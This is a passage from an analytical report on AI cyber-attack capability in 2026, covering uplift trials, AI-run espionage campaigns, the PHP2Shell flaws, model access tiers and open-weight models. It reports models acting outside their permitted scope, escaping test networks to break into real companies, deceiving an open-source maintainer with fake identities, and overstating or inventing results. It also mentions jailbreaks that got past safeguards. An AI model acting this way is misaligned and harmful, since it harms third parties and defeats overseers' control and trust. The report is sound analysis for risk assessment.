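The sign test doesn't measure the size of the benefit, since a small but reliable advantage could also produce wins in 18 pairs. It also can't correct for an unfair comparison. Most testers now use models routinely, so some of the unaided group may have been working without a tool they were used to, and might have done better if they had always worked without one. Each participant also received a flat fee of about $150, which gave them little reason to persist once stuck. The median unaided tester produced two findings in eight hours.

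RAND's trial had nearly four times as many participants as Yu and colleagues' and generally found no statistically significant uplift. RAND's participants consulted 2025 chatbots, while Yu and colleagues' participants had an agent that did much of the work itself. RAND's main measure was also stricter because it counted only completed attacks. Hardly anyone completed the harder challenges, so the model had little chance to make a visible difference on them.

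Using the model cost each tester roughly $7.50, about 5% of their fee, or less than a dollar per additional finding. It also gave the experts more to check, with 411 candidate findings from the assisted group compared with 139 from the other. They rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's findings and about 19% of the other group's. Some of the assisted reports named the wrong machine or overstated what the tester had demonstrated. These errors would matter much less to a criminal than to a client paying for an accurate report.

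### What the person added

The model alone scored 76, more than the average person working with it. Some testers evidently got less out of the model than it achieved on its own, and one scored only 12.

However, the score counts findings no matter where they are. On its own, the model made all 22 of its findings in the outer zone, where it kept working on one application and never got further. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached internal machines, 12 got in through a different application. One of those 12 had first watched the model stall on the same application as in the autonomous run, and told it to switch.

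The testers' persistence also affected their results. When the model's output indicated that it had exhausted the possible routes, one tester prompted it to search more widely, and it then found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can make progress that is difficult for either alone. This is plausible, but the single autonomous run is weak evidence for it. Even if the model alone could get inside 65% of the time, the same rate as the assisted testers, it would still fail a single run 35% of the time.

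Within the assisted group, testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Scores were less correlated with the number of tokens used, at 0.54. Two testers each used about 500 million tokens, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135.

Progress could also lead to more interventions, because a tester who has got inside has more decisions to make. The stage after first entry accounted for 31% of all interventions, more than any other stage. Frequent intervention was not essential to a high score. One tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used about three times as many tokens as the tester who scored 135.

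### The unaided winner

The highest individual score, 158, came from an expert who worked without a model and beat all 20 people who had this model. It is unknown how that expert would have done with it.

Unaided testers also made 16 distinct findings that no assisted tester made, 11 of them high or critical in severity, compared with 58 made only by assisted testers. Two unaided testers got into the internal network through its gateway. The model tried that route for only one assisted tester, who had suggested it, and the attempt failed.

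The assisted testers' attacks resembled each other because the same model suggested the steps. An organisation that hires several testers for independent opinions may therefore get less variety than it expects if they all use the same model.

### Testing outside the permitted area

Out-of-scope actions rose from 8 to 505. These were operations on machines or scans of networks that the testers had no permission to touch. In real work, such actions could disrupt someone else's systems or break the law. This is a problem for professionals and the people who hire them, but not for attackers, who have no authorised scope.

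Four of the assisted testers took 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, so the total overstates how badly the typical tester behaved. But 11 of the other 16 assisted testers also went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 16 unaided testers paired with them.

Assisted testers got further into the network, where they may have come across more forbidden targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without reaching any internal machine.

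In one case, a tester asked the model to check its connection to two permitted networks, and it found a third and tested that too. In another, the model included a forbidden network in a list of options and the tester chose it. The model later identified the network as outside the original scope but continued, treating the tester's choice as permission. Yu and colleagues recommend technical controls that block connections to forbidden machines, because written instructions and human supervision were both unreliable.

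### How practitioners use models, and how far they trust them

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience (median three years). In the previous 12 months, 95% had used a model for this work. The table compares respondents' use of models with their trust in them for three of the survey's six activities.

| Activity | Use a model in more than a quarter of cases | Think a model can do it alone or with limited checking |
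|---|---|---|
| Analysing vulnerabilities and choosing what to attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Extending the attack after first entry | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying flaws and their impact | 79.5% | 36.8% |

Using models to build exploits is also very common, at 90.3%. In all three rows, the share who trust models with the step is a little under half the share who use them for it, so practitioners do not seem to consider any one of these steps uniquely unsafe to hand over. They use models widely for work they think still needs a person, and three quarters of model users substantially check a model's suggestions before building on them.

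Respondents who delegate more are more likely to complain that the model strays outside the scope or other safety limits. Among the 60 who give the model a whole goal and let it plan the steps, 43% named this as one of their main problems, compared with one of the 18 who use it for small pieces of help. This fits the trial, where every assisted tester began by handing over the whole task. Even if models could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risk.

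The survey can't be used to estimate how common model use is among testers worldwide. About 96% of the responses came from mainland China. Respondents also volunteered through security communities, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

The clearest evidence that novices gain more than experts comes from reverse engineering, or working out what a finished program does. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with help from a model such as GPT-4o and one without. The researchers graded each participant's written explanations out of 8 and divided the grade by the minutes spent.

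Novices' rate of understanding nearly doubled with the model, from about 0.04 to about 0.07 points per minute. Experts' rate hardly changed. Models quickly recognised standard algorithms, but an expert may already know these on sight. The models also sometimes misled experts about vulnerabilities.

Basque and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between experts and novices who had a model, but the groups were too small to show that they performed equally well. The measure also rewards speed, so it would favour someone who learned the easy parts quickly and then stopped.

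RAND's results weakly suggest the same thing. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither speedup was statistically significant. The novices' largest gains came on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step.

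*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a live 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. All of them had access to an assistant based on Claude models, so the study can't measure how much access improved their results, but it does show who used the assistant well.

The highest scorers knew both security and AI. Of the participants with little security knowledge but plenty of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. Tang and colleagues suggest that skill with AI can partly replace security knowledge. However, they measured AI skill by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so their measure probably reflects some security experience as well.

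Novices often pasted in a whole challenge and asked for the answer, then asked again when the answer was wrong. This repeated asking worked 13% of the time, while novices overall succeeded on 27% of their tasks and people experienced with AI succeeded on 62%. One participant with no security background did much better by asking the assistant to explain things, and finished second among the complete beginners.

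The same models did better working autonomously than when these participants used them. The best autonomous agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Its run cost about $95. The agent had better tools than the participants' assistant, which may explain some of the difference.

In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, AI-assisted teams had a higher solve rate than human-only teams, and the gap was smaller among the top teams. This suggests that weaker teams gain more from AI, but the organisers grouped teams by final ranking rather than prior skill, so a novice team that did very well with AI would count as elite. Hack The Box also reports that on the easiest challenges, AI-assisted teams had a solve rate of 42.6%, compared with 19.1% for human-only teams. It interprets some of the gain among juniors as an illusion, because they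 may be unable to check the model's output, but the contest did not test this.

Even the effect on speed is uncertain for ordinary teams. In Hack The Box's figures, AI-assisted teams were faster across the field, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average.

These results are compatible if the gain depends on whether the model can complete the task. Beginners have the most to gain when it can, because the model can bring them to a level experts have already reached. If the model gets stuck, only people who notice and know what to try next benefit. Yu and colleagues tested the second kind of task, but their trial can't settle the question because it included almost no beginners and they don't report gains by experience level.

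Some tasks have since moved from the second kind to the first. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same two programs that Basque and colleagues had used. On a seven-point version of the scale, the ten best human performances averaged 6.7 on one program and 5.5 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, averaged 6.8 and 6.0. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 and 47 minutes. A beginner who passed on such a model's answer would look like an expert on these two tasks. The programs are small, though, and Doria and colleagues warn that larger ones can exceed the amount of code a model can take in at once.

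### What a stronger model might change

Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was not the strongest model available, because it could do authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions and had scored well on CyberGym, a test built from known vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the related DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on AISI's shorter tasks. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network. V4.1-Flash had a similar weakness when it worked alone in the trial, finding many separate flaws but failing to get through the network.

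The trial therefore shows that people don't need the best model to get much better results, but not how much more a stronger model would add. GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a better-protected simulated network by itself in every attempt, so a tester with an unrestricted version might have little left to do except choose the target and keep the model within bounds. The gain from access would then be larger, and the tester's experience would matter less.

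Most people can't get an unrestricted version of a model. Of the RAND participants who met refusals, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests. A stronger model that often refuses could help a tester less than a weaker one that cooperates, so the trial's result isn't necessarily the minimum benefit from a better model. The trial also covered only one network and one eight-hour session, and a network with fewer easy flaws in its outer zone could have produced a much smaller gap.

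## Which steps have models carried out against real targets?

Models have carried out every technical step of a cyber operation against real organisations, from reconnaissance to copying data out. Some of these operations were deliberate attacks, in which people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. Others were accidents, in which a model under test broke into systems unrelated to the test. Most of the evidence about both comes from the companies that make the models.

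### The first disclosed campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

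| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to an actual attack |
| Moving through the network | Tested stolen credentials and mapped what they opened | Approved the use of those credentials |
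| Taking data | Extracted the data and sorted it by value | Made the final choice of what to take |

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It gives timings for two parts of the campaign. In one, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours and people for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the model worked for 2 to 6 hours and people for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for at most about 14% of the working time in either part.

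The model often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes in the 2025 university test.

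Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it would not have counted work the attackers did by hand or with other tools. The attackers' real share of the work may therefore be larger than 10–20%. Anthropic's main evidence that the model worked largely alone is the pace, which reached several operations a second. No person could have typed each instruction at that speed, but a program could have sent instructions people had prepared.

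Other experts have questioned the campaign's significance more than its existence. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite independent analysts who stressed that the attackers' tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and who saw the coordination and volume of work as the new element. Anthropic describes the tools in much the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies have a commercial motive for announcing how dangerous their models are, because the companies need enormous sums for training. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks that notes scepticism among security professionals.

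The sceptics had little to check because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could search for. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably not have mentioned the invented results.

### Campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the main cyber cases.

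| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Break-ins reported |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail records taken from at least eight organisations, among other thefts |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | No total given | Several, one of which exposed data from about 200 of the victim's customers |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 | At least three |
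| Russian-speaking thief | About 30 AI companies in four days | At least one AI company, before the wider campaign |
| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 | At least 14 |

The model did technical work in every case, but the attackers directed it to different degrees. The Russian espionage group made each targeting decision itself, while Claude ran commands inside victims' systems, moved through their networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also used AI to rebuild its malicious software when security products recognised it. One ShinyHunters affiliate left nearly all the work to AI agents, which took login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The Changsha group had agents looking for vulnerabilities even while its members were away. One of its searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

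People kept the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to profit from the results and whether the results were any good. Anthropic also cautions that more autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

By 2026, some attackers had built checks for false results into their systems. The thief's agents retested findings before adding them to a report, and the activist had agents vet findings from several AI models. Anthropic gives no error rates, so it's hard to tell how much false results still slowed the attackers.

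According to Anthropic, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is a judgement, because nobody can measure how the same attackers would have done without a model. Some of the attackers were also already experienced. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and one of the students in the Changsha group had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another.

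The activist is a better example of what one person can now do. This person broke into a third of the 42 targets, built a search engine for personal data and filled it with tens of millions of records. The success rate was higher than in the 2025 campaign, but that isn't evidence that models had improved, because political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies.

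Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so the cases don't show what typical misuse looks like or how common it is. They also understate what the best models could do for an attacker, because the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

This time Anthropic published technical traces for several of the campaigns. Microsoft, which was looking at the victims' side, had also described one of the Russian group's methods in July, which helps support Anthropic's account.

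### Evidence from outside the AI companies

The best independent evidence comes from a server that attackers left exposed by mistake. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes files that researchers found on the server in June, including victims' source code, exploit scripts and logs from attacks on government and financial systems in four countries. Because the files came from the attackers' own machine, they don't depend on an AI company's account of its customers.

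Signs of AI on a victim's machines are harder to interpret. In October, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an intrusion at a European government agency in which the attacker reached password data within two hours. The attacker's commands produced neatly labelled output, so Unit 42 inferred that an AI model was reading it, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Unit 42 may be right, but people also write scripts that label their output.

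### Accidents during testing

In the accidents, testers had given the models security challenges with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off, and the models attacked real systems in trying to solve them. No human attacker was choosing targets or correcting the models.

| Tester | Model | What it reached | How it ended or came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | Production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Hugging Face detected and stopped it |
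| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Anthropic found it months later |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Anthropic found it in a later review |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Anthropic found it in a later review |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | One company's web application | The model stopped after recognising that the target was real |
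| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The most serious attempts failed | AISI's monitoring raised an alert |

The OpenAI case, from July 2026, is the most technically impressive. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a zero-day to escape an isolated test network, then combined further zero-days with stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face. They had no access to the source code of the systems they attacked. OpenAI concludes that the abilities models had shown on simulated networks also apply to real ones.

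The case also counts against Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that, in the attacks seen so far, AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound. The claim fits most of the deliberate campaigns, which relied on stolen credentials, missing updates and exposed services, but this attack used zero-days.

Anthropic's cases required much less skill. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into the security company. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, a poor success rate for an attacker unless any victim will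 do.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the models could pursue a real target for many hours without help.

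Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. The BBC reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a single challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These figures measure how often the models acted outside the task, not how often they succeeded.

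In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. One maintainer's refusal is little evidence of how well a model would do if it tried to deceive hundreds of people.

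Simulated networks have had no security staff to notice an attack, so these accidents provide some evidence of whether real defenders do. Defenders caught some of the attacks and missed others. Hugging Face detected the intrusion only after the models had obtained test solutions from its database.

### Did attackers outrun the fixes for PHP?

The web language PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that security researchers had found in AI-assisted audits. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers noticed bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because they didn't seem exploitable. A team at the security firm Calif then used AI to build working exploits. Many people feared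 that attackers would use AI to do the same before websites could install the fixes.

Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By the night of 25 October, sensors run by the security company CrowdSec had recorded attempts from 1,187 internet addresses (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). About 130 new addresses appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, with no sign of the rapid growth that a successful mass attack would probably have caused.

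Few of the early attempts seem to have worked. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. CrowdSec found that no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there was still no mass exploitation.

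The US agency CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers had exploited the flaws, though *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) describes the extent as unclear. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. The security firm CYFIRMA also saw a suspected North Korean group probing 216 servers that were unpatched or only partly protected.

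By 30 October, Whittaker considered a wave of mass hacks "largely averted". But on 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same route. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

The fear was partly justified. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws before a fix existed, and some had broken into real systems within about a week of the fix's release, but the mass attack did not happen. It is less clear what the episode shows about attackers who use AI. Unit 42 first linked the apparently AI-run intrusion at the European agency to the PHP flaws, but later withdrew that link because it couldn't confirm how the attacker got in.

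Defenders also responded unusually fast. CrowdSec's customers had a protective filter nearly four hours before the official fix, and Japanese banks went offline. Attackers might do better against a flaw in less prominent software, because fewer people would be watching for the fix.

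## Who can use these abilities?

The public can't use most of the models that produced the strongest results, at least not in the form that evaluators tested. Anthropic and OpenAI keep some models to themselves and give others only to organisations they have vetted. The models they sell to everyone refuse much of the work involved in an attack. But anyone can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models.

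### Safeguards on and off

Evaluators usually want to know the most a model can do, so they often test it without the public version's safeguards. AISI did this with OpenAI's Astra models on its Zero Energy network. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the same with American models in a joint test with AISI. OpenAI's exploit-building scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from a less restricted version than most customers get. According to Digital Watch, AISI cautioned that its GPT-5.5 results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could do.

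Safeguards don't stop every determined user. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that got around its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many requests got through. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times with Astra would still have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also screens requests with separate filters, looks for misuse afterwards, and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

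Attackers did get useful help from Anthropic's ordinary Claude models in 2026, so safeguards on public models clearly leave some room for misuse.

### Who gets what

| Who can use the model | Example | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The Anthropic research model that attacked Chrome and Windows | Internal controls |
| Vetted organisations | Claude Mythos Preview and its successors | Choice of users |
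| Approved security teams | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Choice of users, with fewer refusals |
| Paying customers | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Anyone with suitable computers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whatever the developer trained in, which users can remove |

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give the defenders of critical software a head start with Mythos Preview. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it invited another 150 organisations, including utilities and healthcare providers, from more than 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

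Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing these organisations makes good use of limited access, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every clinic that installs the update is protected, but it does less for a clinic whose own machines are badly configured.

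Even vetted users can lose access suddenly. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or Fable, the more widely used of its two strongest models, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the trigger was a newly discovered way round the safeguards. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Mythos 5.1, a later version, still went only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

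OpenAI has mostly sold one general model and relaxed its safeguards for approved users. In May, it had three versions of GPT-5.5: the default, one for defenders with "Trusted Access for Cyber", and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Business Today, *OpenAI takes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos with new cybersecurity AI system Daybreak*, 2026). It later divided access into two programmes. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cyber requests, while Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work. One of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is meant for authorised research and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says it is better at some specialised tasks and refuses less often.

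OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses to build exploits.

Some restrictions apply to vetted users too. On 8 December, Anthropic announced that it would not let any customer use Claude to research ways of breaking encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

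### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

The ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity. Meeting either is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
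- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that threshold.

The evidence included Astra's benchmark scores and its attack on a hardened browser. In another test, the model combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account. During OpenAI's test on recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra also found and used two zero-days, even though the task was to exploit known flaws.

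The published evidence does not quite establish the first condition, which requires success against "many" systems. OpenAI describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system. It may have had more evidence than it published, or may have preferred to be cautious. Its summary says that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly weaker than saying it works without human intervention. The later results on Zero Energy gave the second condition some outside support.

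The Critical rating describes what a model can do "with the right tools and access", not what the public version will do. OpenAI could therefore give Astra this rating, its highest, on 1 September and start releasing the model two days later. The framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

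OpenAI sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Because it has a commercial interest in releasing the model, its decision about safeguards needs outside checking more than the Critical rating does. The rating brought delays and extra costs, though it may also have been good publicity.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

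AISI estimates the gap by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the closed model with about the same result as the open one, and counting the months between their release dates. The table also includes the comparison AISI published in December.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, about equal | 4 months |
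| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5, about equal | About 4 months |

The estimated lag of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer ranges. However, only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, so comparing models on them provides little evidence about the hardest work.

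GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long attack going. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

It is less certain that the gap has narrowed. The two ranges, four to seven months and six to ten months, overlap, and each is based on a few models. AISI has not published the detailed 2025 results, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

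The practical gap between closed and open-weight models grows between open-weight releases, then shrinks suddenly when a better open-weight model comes out. Mythos 5 was about four months old when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it in October. If no better open-weight model appears by February, the best one will match a closed model that is about eight months old. Developers of closed models also have stronger models they haven't released, so a gap measured from release dates understates how far ahead they are internally.

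Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give the weaker model many more attempts, which would make up for some failures but not for a step that the model can never do.

### Kimi K3

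The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Before the weights were public, CAISI and AISI jointly tested the model and judged it "significantly below" the most capable closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
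|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without fully exploiting any flaw, so the score must include credit for partial progress.

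Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which no open-weight model had done before in AISI's published tests. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, the result shows that a model anyone can download can sometimes complete the rest of an attack on a small, weakly defended network once the attacker has a foothold there.

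A large difference in scores can reflect a short gap in time. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones in AISI's April test, about the same as Kimi K3. By this rough comparison, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. The difference in ability looks so large because closed models improved very quickly that spring.

CAISI also estimates each model's overall cyber ability by combining its results across many tasks. On its scale, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's estimate is unusually uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

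Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, while the American models' safeguards had to be switched off for the test. A member of the public might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, despite its lower scores.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights in November. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

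The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had failed 66.7% of the time. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement. They may still have been worthwhile because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports results on three new ranges with stronger security measures than The Last Ones. According to Martin, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small company network, in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model completed Zero Energy, which both Astra models had solved.

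There were too few tests to show that the two models are equally good. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 40% and Kimi's were 20%, Kimi would still score higher in about one set of tests in ten. But the results agree across three ranges, and a large advantage for Mythos 5 would probably have appeared in at least one of them.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI tested Kimi as released and Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. Kimi did not refuse any requests. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running such a model privately takes powerful hardware, but an attacker can rent it.

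AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed roughly the same. It quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April.

### Does restriction help defenders?

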